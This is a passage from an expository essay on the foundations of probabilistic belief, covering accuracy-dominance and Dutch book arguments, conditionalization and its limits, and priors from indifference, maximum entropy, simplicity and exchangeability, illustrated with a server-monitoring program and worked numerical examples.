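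De Finetti proved the general result for the Brier score, and in 1998 the philosopher James Joyce used dominance to argue that rational credences must be probabilities. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) extended the theorem to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if an agent expects the lowest error when it reports its actual credence. Under any such continuous rule, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. Their proof follows the picture above but replaces squared distance with a more general measure of separation.

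*Dominating countably many forecasts* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2014) proves that, for a large class of scoring rules, the betting and accuracy tests rule out the same credences. The tests differ in the harm to be avoided, which is sure loss in the betting test and needless inaccuracy in the accuracy test. Besides the theorem, the accuracy argument needs two premises: that legitimate measures of error are continuous and proper, and that it is irrational to keep credences when others are certain to be more accurate and are not themselves dominated.

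### Which measures of error count?

Changing the measure can reverse the result. Suppose error is the absolute difference between credence and truth instead of its square. The program then scores 1.5 if the server is faulty and 0.5 if it isn't, and so do credences of 0.25 and 0.75. No other pair does better in both cases, because the two scores of any pair sum to 2. With three equally likely possibilities, an incoherent set of credences even dominates a coherent one. Credences of 1/3 in each have a total error of 4/3 whichever is true, while credences of 0 in all three have a total error of only 1.

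Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule. An agent with a credence of 0.2 in a fault expects an absolute error of 0.32 on that proposition if it reports 0.2, but only 0.2 if it reports 0. Joyce argued in 2009 that this disqualifies the measure. Suppose the agent knows that the chance of a fault is exactly 0.2. The evidence then requires a credence of 0.2, but under absolute error an agent with that credence expects a lower one to be more accurate. Joyce thinks every probability function is the only rational response to some body of evidence, so he rejects any measure that would lead an agent with probabilistic credences to expect other credences to be more accurate.

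Hájek has criticised this argument because it protects coherent credences but not incoherent ones. But the argument isn't circular, because someone can accept that known chances sometimes require coherent credences without having decided whether incoherent credences are ever permissible. Ben Levinstein offers a different defence, building on work by the statistician Mark Schervish. He measures a credence by the quality of the decisions it leads to, and arrives at proper scoring rules. However, this reintroduces the practical considerations that the accuracy argument was supposed to avoid.

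Requiring a proper measure also fixes the scale of the credences, which Cox's theorem leaves open. Predd and colleagues describe a 1982 result by the statistician Dennis Lindley, who allowed a broader class of measures and found that credences avoid dominance exactly when some transformation makes them coherent. The agent that reports squared probabilities does badly on the Brier score, but nothing would dominate it if the scorer took square roots first. The accuracy argument therefore rules out that agent only if the measure must be proper for the numbers as reported.

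The other technical conditions are less of a worry. Mathematicians have shown that the score need not be a sum over separate propositions. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, also replaces continuity with the weakest condition that suffices. Some sudden jumps in the score are harmless, such as an infinite penalty for giving zero credence to what turns out to be true, but others allow incoherent credences that no coherent ones dominate. Pruss constructs an example of the harmful kind, a proper measure for two possibilities whose scores jump as the credence passes 1/2.

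Levinstein raises the more serious difficulty that the importance of an error may depend on how the world turns out. For example, a person's well-being matters a great deal to someone who falls in love with them and very little to someone who never meets them. If the weights on errors vary in this way, the measure of inaccuracy is no longer proper and the dominance argument fails.

### Objections that accept the error measure

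Even if critics agree to use proper measures, the many such measures may recommend different replacements. A replacement that is safe on one measure might risk a very large error on another, so an agent with no favourite measure might reasonably keep its current credences. The program doesn't face this problem with the two most familiar measures. Under the logarithmic score, which adds up the negative logarithm of the credence in each truth (and of 1 minus the credence in each falsehood), 0.25 and 0.75 are also more accurate in both cases. But in general, the objection has force unless the agent has reason to choose a single measure.

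Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argue that moving to a dominating pair of credences can conflict with the evidence. Suppose the program's 0.2 comes from reliable records showing that 20% of such servers are faulty. Every pair that dominates its credences on the Brier score gives "faulty" some number other than 0.2, and so departs from the records. The records also seem to support 0.8 for "not faulty", but the table shows that 0.2 and 0.8 do worse than the original credences if the server is faulty. Dominance is a sign that something is wrong with the program's credences, but it doesn't follow that the program should switch to the nearest coherent pair.

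The argument also assumes that credences don't affect what they are about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a mind-reader who controls the outcome. In the server example, she makes the server faulty if the program's credences in "faulty" and "not faulty" are 0.8 and 0.1. For any other pair, she makes it healthy if the credence in "faulty" is above 0.5, and faulty otherwise. The incoherent pair then scores 0.05, and every other pair scores at least 0.25. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept that these are the only rational credences in such a case, and limit the dominance premise to cases where believing something doesn't influence whether it is true. Jason Konek and Levinstein keep the premise, because they think beliefs should fit the world and shouldn't be chosen for their effects on it. The limitation matters for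 forecasting systems whose users act on the output, because a confident forecast of a fault may prompt the repair that prevents it.

A learned agent's internal states may not aim at accuracy at all. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that a false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas the internal states of a network trained only to predict text are defective only if they predict text badly. Such a network could predict text successfully using a false picture of the world if that picture was simpler and fitted the training text well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the network may have no beliefs to which norms of coherence apply. In their view, further training that rewards truthful answers can change this by giving the internal states truth as a goal. However, human raters also reward answers for being helpful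 or concise, and they can reward only what looks true to them, so accuracy is at most one goal among several for a chat assistant.

### Coherent credences can be badly wrong

If the program changed its credences to 0.99 for "faulty" and 0.01 for "not faulty", no gambler could make a Dutch book against it and no other credences would dominate its own. But if the server was healthy, the program's Brier score would be about 1.96, worse than the 0.13 for its original incoherent credences. The theorem guarantees that some coherent credences are more accurate than the original pair whether or not the server is faulty, but most are not.

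Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster's credences are coherent on any list of questions, so the linear program would compute a guaranteed profit of zero. Training a model to reduce that profit could therefore produce a dogmatic model as easily as a well-informed one. Andrews accepts this and recommends combining such a penalty with other training signals, since the beliefs of a model that satisfies the axioms "could be terrible".

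Accuracy dominance can't separate good coherent credences from bad ones either. Predd and colleagues show that no coherent set of credences dominates another. For example, a credence of 0.99 that the server is faulty is more accurate than a credence of 0.01 if the server is faulty, and less accurate if it isn't. Choosing between them requires evidence about the server and a rule for how that evidence should change the program's credences.

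## Do the axioms dictate how evidence changes belief?

The probability axioms don't supply that rule, because they constrain only the credences an agent holds at one moment. Suppose the engineer's credence in a fault is 0.2 before the alert and 0.9 after it, and her credence in "not faulty" is 0.8 before and 0.1 after. Her credences are coherent at both times, so no gambler could make a Dutch book from her prices at either moment, and no other credences would dominate hers. Yet before the alert, her credence in a fault given an alert was 3/7, not 0.9.

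Bayes' rule also concerns only the credences she holds before the alert, so it doesn't close this gap. Conditionalization, the rule that she should adopt 3/7 once the alert fires, therefore needs its own argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a separate principle.

### A Dutch book spread over time

David Lewis set out the betting argument in *Why conditionalize?*, a handout he wrote for a course in 1972. Paul Teller was the first to publish the argument, with Lewis's permission. Suppose a monitoring program starts with the same credences as the engineer but plans to set its credence in a fault to 0.6, instead of 3/7, if the alert fires. A gambler who knows this plan makes two bets with the program beforehand, and a third only if the alert fires. The table shows the program's gains and losses in dollars.

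| The program's side of the bet | Alert, faulty | Alert, healthy | No alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells for $0.18 a ticket that pays $1 if the alert fires and the server is faulty | −0.82 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Buys for $0.252 a ticket that pays $0.60 if the alert fires | +0.348 | +0.348 | −0.252 |
| After an alert, buys for $0.60 a ticket that pays $1 if the server is faulty | +0.40 | −0.60 | no bet |
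| Total | −0.072 | −0.072 | −0.072 |

Each price is fair by the program's credences at the time. The program pays a net $0.072 on the first two bets. If no alert fires, neither ticket pays and the gambler keeps that money. If the alert fires, the program collects $0.60 on the second ticket and spends it on the third, which pays $1 exactly when the program owes $1 on the first.

The loss equals the probability of the evidence times the gap between the planned credence and the conditional one, here 0.42 × (0.6 − 3/7). If the program planned a credence below 3/7, the gambler would take the other side of every bet. He cannot profit only if the program plans to adopt exactly 3/7. Brian Skyrms proved that no such strategy works against an agent who conditionalizes.

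A change of mind alone does not create a Dutch book. Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, describes a rational agent who has a credence of 0.6 in some proposition and pays $0.60 for a ticket on it. Later evidence lowers the credence to 0.4, and the agent pays another $0.60 for a ticket against it. The two tickets together cost $1.20 and will return $1. But nobody could have planned to profit from these trades, because the evidence might have raised the credence instead. The gambler in Lewis's argument, by contrast, cannot lose money, even though he knows no more about the server than the program does.

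The gambler does need the plan to name a single credence for each piece of evidence. Suppose the program's plan permits either 0.3 or 0.6 after an alert and leaves open which it will adopt. The gambler has to place his first bets before he knows whether the program's credence will be above or below 3/7. It follows from a theorem in Pettigrew (2019), *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, that no choice of bets guarantees him a profit. The plan therefore avoids a sure loss, although it doesn't permit 3/7, the credence that conditionalization requires.

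### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, judge plans by how accurate the resulting credences are likely to be. Before the alert, the program can work out the error it expects from any plan. If it plans to adopt a credence of q in a fault after an alert, the cases in which the alert fires add

0.18 × (1 − q)² + 0.24 × q²

to its expected squared error on "faulty". This is smallest at q = 3/7, where it is about 0.103. It is about 0.115 for a plan to adopt 0.6, and about 0.125 for a plan to ignore the alert and stay at 0.2.

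The general proof follows the same steps. The weights 0.18 and 0.24 are in the ratio 3 to 4, as are the conditional credences 3/7 and 4/7. Under a proper scoring rule, an agent with those credences minimizes its expected error by reporting them. The cases without an alert form a separate sum with weights 0.02 and 0.56, which is smallest at a credence of 1/29, or about 0.03. Since the program can choose its response to each piece of evidence separately, the best overall plan is to conditionalize on whichever piece arrives.

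*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013) gives the matching proof for decisions, with the utilities of acts in place of accuracy scores. Suppose the only remedy for a fault has a utility of −20, and leaving a faulty server running still has a utility of −40. The remedy is then worth applying when the credence in a fault is above 0.5. A program that moves to 0.6 after an alert will apply it, which adds 0.42 × −20 = −8.4 to the expected utility calculated from its prior. A program that moves to 3/7 will leave the server alone, which adds only 0.18 × −40 = −7.2. Both programs would make the same choice about the restart with utility −10, so a bad plan lowers expected utility only in some decisions.

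These arguments can also count against the plan that permits both 0.3 and 0.6, depending on how we score it. Pettigrew shows that if the plan's score is the average over the credences it permits, conditionalizing has a better expected score under the prior. If each possibility instead specifies which credence the program will adopt, the prior can be extended so that the plan's expected score is as good as any other's. Averaging seems reasonable for a program that picks its answer at random, since the average is then its expected performance.

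Both arguments use the agent's own prior to calculate how well the plan is expected to do. *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (Briggs and Pettigrew, 2018) removes the need for this expectation. It shows that if a prior and a plan together violate conditionalization, some other prior and plan have a better combined accuracy score however things turn out. This still doesn't determine which prior to start from.

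### Order, repetition and expected change

Conditionalization has consequences that an observer can check without knowing the agent's reasoning. One concerns how evidence combines. The joint likelihood ratio for two pieces of evidence is the ratio for the first multiplied by the ratio for the second given the first. If two alerts are independent given whether the server is faulty, the ratio for the second doesn't depend on the first, and together they give odds of 9:4 that the server is faulty, a credence of 9/13.

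The order in which independent evidence arrives makes no difference, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Suppose a diagnostic test comes back clean with probability 0.4 for a faulty server and 0.8 for a healthy one, a ratio of 1/2. If an alert comes before the clean test, the odds go from 1:4 to 3:4 and then to 3:8. If the clean test comes first, they go from 1:4 to 1:8 and then to 3:8. Order makes no difference for dependent evidence either, but the agent has to recalculate the second ratio given the first piece of evidence. For example, if a second alert automatically repeats the first, its ratio is 1 and the credence stays at 3/7.

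Another consequence is the martingale property: the posterior an agent expects to have equals its prior. The program expects to move to 3/7 with probability 0.42 and to 1/29 with probability 0.58, and

0.42 × 3/7 + 0.58 × 1/29 = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.2.

The two products are the credences in "faulty and alert" and "faulty and no alert", which must add up to the credence in "faulty". An agent therefore can't expect evidence to raise its credence on average. If some evidence would raise the credence, other possible evidence must lower it. The program that plans to move to 0.6 after an alert, and to 1/29 otherwise, has an expected posterior of 0.272. This is 0.072 above its prior, which is also the amount it can be made to lose.

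Passing this check doesn't prove that an agent conditionalizes. An agent that ignores all evidence passes, and so does one that moves to only 0.3 after an alert and about 0.128 without one. Researchers who test language models for the martingale property or for order effects can therefore find violations, but finding none doesn't show how well the model uses its evidence.

### Measuring the strength of evidence

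Some AI systems of the 1970s stored a number for the strength of each piece of evidence and used it to adjust beliefs. The medical program MYCIN called its numbers certainty factors. Heckerman (1986), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, asked what any such measure must look like, and modelled his answer on Cox's argument. His premises are:

- **Sufficiency.** The prior and the measure of the update together determine the posterior, which rises with each of them.
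- **Consistency.** Logically equivalent propositions give the same update.
- **Combination.** The update from two pieces of evidence depends only on the update from the first and the update from the second given the first.

Since an agent can group three pieces of evidence in two ways, these premises lead to the associativity equation from Cox's proof, and by Aczél's theorem, combining evidence is again addition on some scale. Comparing updating in two steps with updating all at once also shows that the measure is the rescaled posterior minus the rescaled prior.

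Many measures still satisfy these premises, including the plain difference between posterior and prior. Heckerman therefore assumes that beliefs are probabilities and adds a premise about independence. If two pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis and given its negation, learning one must not change the size of the update from the other. The plain difference violates this premise. Three independent alerts take the program from 0.2 to 0.43, 0.69 and 0.87, so the differences are 0.23, 0.26 and 0.18 even though the alerts are identical, while the likelihood ratio is 3 each time. Heckerman proves that only the likelihood ratio and increasing transformations of it, such as its logarithm, satisfy all the premises.

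Heckerman takes the posterior to be the conditional credence, so he assumes that agents conditionalize and derives only how to measure the evidence when they do. His use of Aczél's theorem also requires the associativity equation to hold over a whole range of values, which is the kind of assumption Halpern challenged in Cox's proof. But anyone who wants to store the strength of an alert once and reuse it has reason to accept the independence premise, because they can't do that without it.

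### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Conditionalization applies when the agent becomes certain of its evidence. Suppose instead that the engineer hears a faint beep in a noisy room and becomes 70% confident that the alert fired. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed that she average the two credences she would have had if certain, weighted by her new confidence in each case:

0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 1/29 = 0.31.

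When the weights are 1 and 0, Jeffrey's rule reduces to conditionalization. Jeffrey's rule assumes that the beep changes her confidence in the alert without changing what she would infer about the server from an alert. Gallow notes that betting arguments support this rule too, as long as every experience she might have changes her confidence in the same set of alternatives.

The rule takes the 70% as given. One could try to derive it by conditionalizing on a description of the sound, but Jeffrey denied that people always have prior credences about such things. Under the rule, the order of the evidence can also change the result. If one sound leaves the engineer 70% confident of an alert and a later one leaves her 50% confident, she ends with a credence of about 0.23 in a fault. In the reverse order, she ends with 0.31. Order stops mattering if she treats each sound as having a fixed likelihood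 ratio, because her confidence after each sound then depends on what she heard before.

Neither rule covers evidence the agent gave a credence of zero, because the calculation would divide by zero. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) reviews a separate tradition of research on which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts what an agent already believes.

### How the evidence reached the agent

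The arguments for conditionalization also assume that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. "The alert fired" and "the alert did not fire" form a partition, but the obvious description of the evidence in the Monty Hall puzzle does not. In the puzzle, one of three doors hides a prize, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door to reveal a goat. If he opens door 3, the contestant learns that the prize isn't there, and conditionalizing on that fact gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each.

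But the host could also have opened door 2, and "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" are both true if the prize is behind door 1. The contestant should conditionalize on the event that the host opened door 3. That event has probability 1/2 if the prize is behind door 1 and the host chooses at random, and probability 1 if the prize is behind door 2. The odds of door 1 to door 2 are therefore 1:2, and door 1 keeps its probability of 1/3. If the host always opened door 3 when he could, the odds would be even.

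Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, call the three prize locations the naive space and say that conditioning works in a larger space that includes the host's protocol. Conditioning in the naive space gives the right answer under "coarsening at random", which roughly means that the agent is equally likely to receive a message in every case where it is true. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which no protocol could meet this condition. Someone rolls a die and announces either that the result is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or that it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}. A 1 or a 2 forces the first announcement, and a 5 or a 6 forces the second. The condition would therefore require both announcements to be certain after a 3 or a 4, which is impossible because only one is made.

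Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, applies the point to Greaves and Wallace's result. Greaves and Wallace assume that the possible evidence forms a partition and that the agent is certain that whatever it learns is true. Without those assumptions, the plan with the greatest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the fact that one learned E, instead of on E itself. In Schoenfield's example, someone turns on a radio and may learn that it is raining in Singapore. It could be raining there without her learning it, for instance if she hears only static.

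The difference can be large. Suppose the monitoring program learns of alerts only from a technician, who passes on every alert from a faulty server but only half of those from healthy ones. The probability that the server is faulty and she reports an alert is 0.18, and the probability that it is healthy and she reports one is 0.12. After a report, the program's credence in a fault should be 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.6. The plan that lost $0.072 when the program received every alert is now the correct one. A program that has her reporting rates but conditionalizes only on "the alert fired" would have a credence of 3/7, and a gambler could take about $0.051 from it.

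Gallow concludes that the betting argument conflicts with the usual understanding of conditionalization, on which the right response to evidence depends only on the prior and on what the agent learned. The betting argument makes the right response also depend on what the agent might have learned instead. Lewis avoided the conflict by holding that an ideally rational agent's possible evidence always forms a partition. One might defend this by saying that all evidence is about the agent's own experience, but Schoenfield replies that people can fail to notice features of their experience, such as a newsreader's accent.

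Conditionalizing on the arrival of the message looks like the better policy for anyone designing an agent, and it leaves the mathematics unchanged. But the designer also needs probabilities for what the technician would have said in each case, and Grünwald and Halpern warn that these are often unclear and that the larger space can become unmanageable.

### Distrusted sources

An agent may know how a source is supposed to work and still doubt that the source works that way. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) isolate the axiom that rules out such doubt, which they call Homogeneity. Under this axiom, multiplying the probability of a signal by the same factor under every hypothesis leaves the posterior unchanged. An alert with probabilities of 0.009 and 0.003 under the two hypotheses should then change the program's belief as much as an alert with probabilities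 of 0.9 and 0.3, since both have a likelihood ratio of 3.

In Noor and Yang's counterexample, someone receives a text message asking for money. The message suggests that the sender is in trouble if it comes from a family member. Such a request from an acquaintance is so unlikely that the recipient suspects a scam, even if a genuine request would be equally good evidence of need from either sender.

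Homogeneity and several other axioms together imply that the agent must update by Bayes' rule, taking the source as described. One of the other axioms requires that if an agent prefers one act to another whichever of two sources produced a signal, it must still prefer that act when it is unsure which one did. When Noor and Yang drop Homogeneity and keep the rest, the agent must still use Bayes' rule, but it applies the rule to a mixture of the stated source and some other source that it suspects. The weight on the stated source measures the agent's trust.

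Suppose the program assigns a 95% probability to the alert working as documented and 5% to it being broken and firing half the time, whether or not there is a fault. The common alert then has a likelihood of 0.88 if there is a fault and 0.31 if there isn't, and the credence in a fault rises to about 0.42, close to 3/7. For the rare alert, the likelihoods are about 0.034 and 0.028, and the credence rises only to 0.23. The rare alert is mostly evidence that the alert system is broken, and after it fires, the probability that the system works as documented falls from 95% to about 14%.

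In an experiment, a subject who hears that an alert has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 and answers 0.35 may be updating badly, or may be applying Bayes' rule to a source it only partly believes. Noor and Yang's theorem offers a way to tell the difference, because in the second case a single level of trust and a single suspected source must account for the subject's answers as the stated probabilities vary. Many established models of biased updating keep Homogeneity and give up other axioms, so they predict a different pattern of answers.

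### Forgetting, and keeping to a plan

An agent that conditionalizes stays certain of whatever it has learned, because its credence in E given E is 1 and further conditionalizing can't lower it. A program that deletes its logs overnight violates this if it is certain today that the alert fired but its credence will return to 0.42 tomorrow. A gambler can sell it a ticket today for $1 that pays $1 if the alert fired, then buy the ticket back tomorrow for $0.42. But deleting old logs may be sensible for a program with limited storage, so the predictable loss doesn't seem to prove that the program is irrational.

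Self-doubt raises a related problem. Suppose the program knows that a faulty software update will set its credence in a server fault to 0.9 tonight, whatever the evidence. A gambler can buy a ticket from it for $0.20 now and sell it back for $0.90 tomorrow. The program could prevent this by raising its credence to 0.9 immediately. The Reflection Principle, which roughly requires agents to believe now what they expect to believe later, would demand this even though the coming error is no evidence of a server fault. Anna Mahtani observes in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that a betting argument supports this principle despite compelling counterexamples. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate sound betting arguments from misleading ones, but Mahtani thinks it is too strict and misjudges some cases of self-doubt.

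Finally, both main arguments apply to plans or dispositions before the evidence arrives. Suppose the program planned to adopt 3/7, but when the alert fires it adopts 0.6. By its new credences, 0.6 has the lowest expected error, so the accuracy calculation no longer gives it a reason to return to 3/7. Criticising the change requires two further claims, that the program ought to have made a plan and that it ought to keep to it. Bas van Fraassen has denied the first claim and Pettigrew the second. The betting argument doesn't show that the change is wrong either, because Pettigrew proves that any single new set of credences that assigns the evidence probability 1 belongs to some plan that no gambler can exploit.

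A critic can argue differently about a program with fixed code, because the program was disposed all along to respond to an alert as it does. If the code determines one response to each input, the arguments for conditionalizing apply to that disposition without assuming anything about keeping promises to oneself. If the program draws its answers at random, as language models often do, the Dutch book argument may fail, and the case for conditionalizing then rests on expected accuracy.

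## Why can two agents obey every axiom and still disagree?

Conditionalization turns old credences into new ones, so an agent needs some credences to start from, and the axioms leave these almost entirely free. Suppose two engineers test a new repair script on ten faulty servers, and it works on eight. Both assume that the script has some fixed but unknown chance of success. The first starts with a uniform prior, which spreads her credence evenly over every chance from 0 to 1. The second starts with a prior called Beta(50, 50), which puts about 95% of her credence on chances between 0.4 and 0.6. For any prior Beta(a, b), the probability that the next attempt will succeed is

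(a + successes) / (a + b + trials).

The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so the first engineer's prediction is 9/12 = 0.75. The second engineer's is 58/110, or about 0.53. Both engineers have coherent credences and conditionalized, so neither can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss.

Agents can also disagree about the likelihoods. Suppose the engineer with the monitoring alert gives an alert a probability of 0.9 if the server is faulty and 0.3 if it is healthy. A colleague thinks that routine maintenance on healthy servers sets off most alerts, and so reverses the two probabilities. Both start with a credence of 0.2 in a fault. After three independent alerts, the engineer's credence is 0.87 and the colleague's is less than 0.01.

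Some coherent priors don't support learning from experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that after an agent sees a hundred black ravens, its credence that the next raven will be black may rise, stay the same or fall, depending on its prior. Subjective Bayesians accept every coherent prior, while objective Bayesians propose further axioms to rule some of them out.

### Indifference

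The oldest such axiom is the principle of indifference, which requires an agent to give equal credence to possibilities when it has no more reason to believe one than another. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, gives the example of a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. If a detective has no further evidence but is confident that the gardener did it, she seems unreasonable, although her credences may be coherent.

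As with the question of life around Sirius, the probability the principle gives can depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. In an example from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If every length is equally likely, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But a 1 cm cube has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre, and volumes go up to 8, so if every volume is equally likely, the probability is 1/8.

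Roger White replies that the mistake lies in how the agent judges its evidence. The contradiction arises only if the agent judges its evidence to be evenly balanced over lengths and also over volumes. White argues that these two judgements conflict even before the agent assigns any credences, so at least one must be wrong. This defends the principle, but the agent still has to work out which judgement to give up.

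Harold Jeffreys and Jaynes looked for priors that don't depend on the choice of units or scale. If a square's side is between 1 and 4 cm, they would give equal credence to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio, so 1 to 2 cm and 2 to 4 cm each get 1/2. The matching areas, 1 to 4 and 4 to 16 square centimetres, also have the same ratio, so they get 1/2 each too. But this doesn't help with the cube factory, where lengths go down to zero. There are infinitely many ranges with the same ratio below 2 cm (1 to 2 cm, 1/2 to 1 cm, and so on), and equal credences in all of them can't sum to 1.

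Indifference can also prevent learning. Schwarz imagines a world with 1,000 ravens, where an observer has seen 100 and all were black. If each raven is either black or white and every pattern of colours is equally likely at the start, the remaining 900 ravens are like tosses of a fair coin, and the probability that they are all black is 1 in 2^900. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates*, notes that with such a prior, the probability of each new result stays at 1/2 whatever the agent observes.

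If the observer instead treats every total number of black ravens, from 0 to 1,000, as equally likely, the probability that the next raven is black is 101/102, and the probability that all 1,000 are black is about 0.1. An agent with this prior learns quickly, while an agent with the earlier prior learns nothing, even though both apply indifference to the same ravens.

### Maximum entropy

Indifference gives no guidance when the evidence favours some possibilities over others. In 1957 Jaynes proposed a generalization based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the entropy is

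−(p₁ ln p₁ + ... + pₙ ln pₙ),

which is largest when they are all equal. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the agent adopts the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit its evidence.

Jaynes's best-known example is a die that has averaged 4.5 over many tosses, where a fair die would average 3.5. Many distributions have a mean of 4.5, including one that gives 1/2 each to 4 and 5, but that one rules out the other four faces for no reason. To find the maximum, we set the derivative of the entropy to zero while holding the total probability at 1 and the mean at 4.5. This makes ln p(x) a straight-line function of the number of spots x, so

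p(x) = e^(λx) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables* solves numerically for the value of λ that gives a mean of 4.5 and finds about 0.371. Each face is then about 1.45 times as likely as the face with one spot fewer. The first row of the table shows the result, and the second shows a rival answer.

| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
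|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Rival rule (q = 2) | 0.024 | 0.081 | 0.138 | 0.195 | 0.252 | 0.310 |

In 1980 John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to derive the principle from axioms on how to choose a distribution. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, list them as follows:

- **Uniqueness.** The method gives one answer.
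- **Permutation invariance.** Relabelling the outcomes makes no difference.
- **Subset independence.** The agent can treat separate groups of outcomes one at a time or all together, with the same result.
- **System independence.** Given separate evidence about independent systems, the agent can treat the systems one at a time or jointly, with the same result.
- **Maximality.** With no evidence, the answer is the uniform distribution.

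Shore and Johnson concluded that only the ordinary entropy satisfies the axioms. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, argues that such proofs are either flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that a whole family of measures, the Rényi entropies, meets the reasonable part of the requirements. Jizba and Korbel restate his theorem: the axioms allow an agent to maximize

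(p₁^q + ... + pₙ^q)^(1/(1−q))

for any positive q. The ordinary entropy corresponds to the limit as q approaches 1. With q = 2, the agent minimizes the sum of the squared probabilities, which gives the second row of the table.

The disagreement is about system independence. Suppose an agent knows that each of two components works with probability 0.7 but doesn't know whether they are connected. Maximizing the ordinary entropy gives a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 that both work. Maximizing the generalized entropy with q = 2 gives 0.45. Shore and Johnson's proof assumes that the agent should treat the components as independent. Jizba and Korbel object that having no evidence of a connection is different from knowing there is none.

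They are right about this, but the rule with q = 2 is no more cautious. It lowers the probability that both components fail from 0.09 to 0.05, so it treats one failure as evidence against the other. Independence seems the better default when nothing suggests a link. Jizba and Korbel's cases come from physics, where there can be reason to expect correlations. In *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, Somazzi (2025) likewise recommends the wider family for strongly correlated systems. An agent therefore needs some knowledge of the system to choose q.

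A separate problem is how to turn data into a constraint. Uffink (1996) points out in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle* that the usual method, setting the expected value equal to the observed average, is not the only option. This method gives the same probabilities after two die tosses of 4 and 5 as after a million tosses that average 4.5. An agent that starts with a prior over the die's possible biases and conditionalizes on the tosses would normally respond much more weakly to the two tosses than to the million. Frieden (1985), in *Dice, entropy, and likelihood*, found that Bayesian solutions to Jaynes's die problem differ radically from the maximum entropy solution. Someone who accepts the arguments for conditionalization therefore has a reason not to apply maximum entropy directly to observed averages.

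### Simplicity

Schwarz suggests that we expect all the ravens to be black because this is simpler than supposing that the first 100 are black and the rest white. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff made this idea precise by treating each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the data. A program that is L binary digits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−L), so each extra digit halves the weight.

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, called the reference machine. Any universal machine can run programs written for another if it first reads a translator. Switching machines therefore lengthens the shortest program for a hypothesis by at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every hypothesis. This result is called the invariance theorem. If the translator has 100 binary digits, switching machines can cut a hypothesis's weight by a factor of at most 2^100. The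 hypothesis can make up this loss against a rival with 100 observations that it predicted with certainty and the rival gave a probability of 1/2 each.

The choice of machine therefore matters less and less for prediction as data accumulates. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the translator can be. Schwarz observes that for any theory, one could design a language that expresses it in a single letter. He thinks there must be a privileged language for measuring simplicity, but admits he doesn't know how to define it.

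The problem is worse for an agent that acts. In 2015 Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent that uses a prior like Solomonoff's to choose the actions with the greatest expected reward. They constructed reference machines that give a very high prior to worlds in which any departure from a particular policy ends all future reward. AIXI then follows that policy, even if it is a poor one, as long as its expected reward stays far enough above zero. Because AIXI doesn't try the alternatives, it never gets the evidence that would prove it wrong.

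### Exchangeability and unknown chances

The engineers with the repair script disagreed about its chance of success, but both assumed it had one. De Finetti, who thought probabilities are only degrees of belief, showed how to replace this assumption with the assumption that an agent's credences are exchangeable. Credences about a series of trials are exchangeable if the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. For example, eight successes followed by two failures must be as likely as two failures followed by eight successes.

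De Finetti's theorem covers a series that could continue forever. If the agent's credences about it are exchangeable, there is exactly one prior over chances θ between 0 and 1 for which

P(a particular sequence with k successes in n trials) = the average of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n−k) over that prior.

The agent therefore has the same credences as if it believed in a fixed, unknown chance of success and had a prior over its value. Suppose there are N trials. Given the total number of successes, every order is equally likely, so the first few trials are like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. When N is huge, removing a few balls hardly changes the mixture, so the draws behave like independent trials whose chance of success is the overall proportion of successes. The agent's credences about that proportion become the prior over chances.

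The theorem can fail for a short series. Suppose we draw both balls from an urn that holds one white and one black. The two orders are equally likely, but the colors never match. If the draws were independent with a fixed chance of white, they would match with probability at least 1/2, whatever that chance was, so no prior over chances fits this urn.

Exchangeability is reasonable when the order of the tests carries no information. Picking servers at random from a large fleet and testing the script on each would make this approximately true. The assumption is much less reasonable if the tests are spread over several months, because a software update might have broken the script in that time. If the first 500 attempts succeeded and the next 500 failed, the engineer with the uniform prior would still give the next attempt a 1/2 probability of success, while most people would expect another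 failure.

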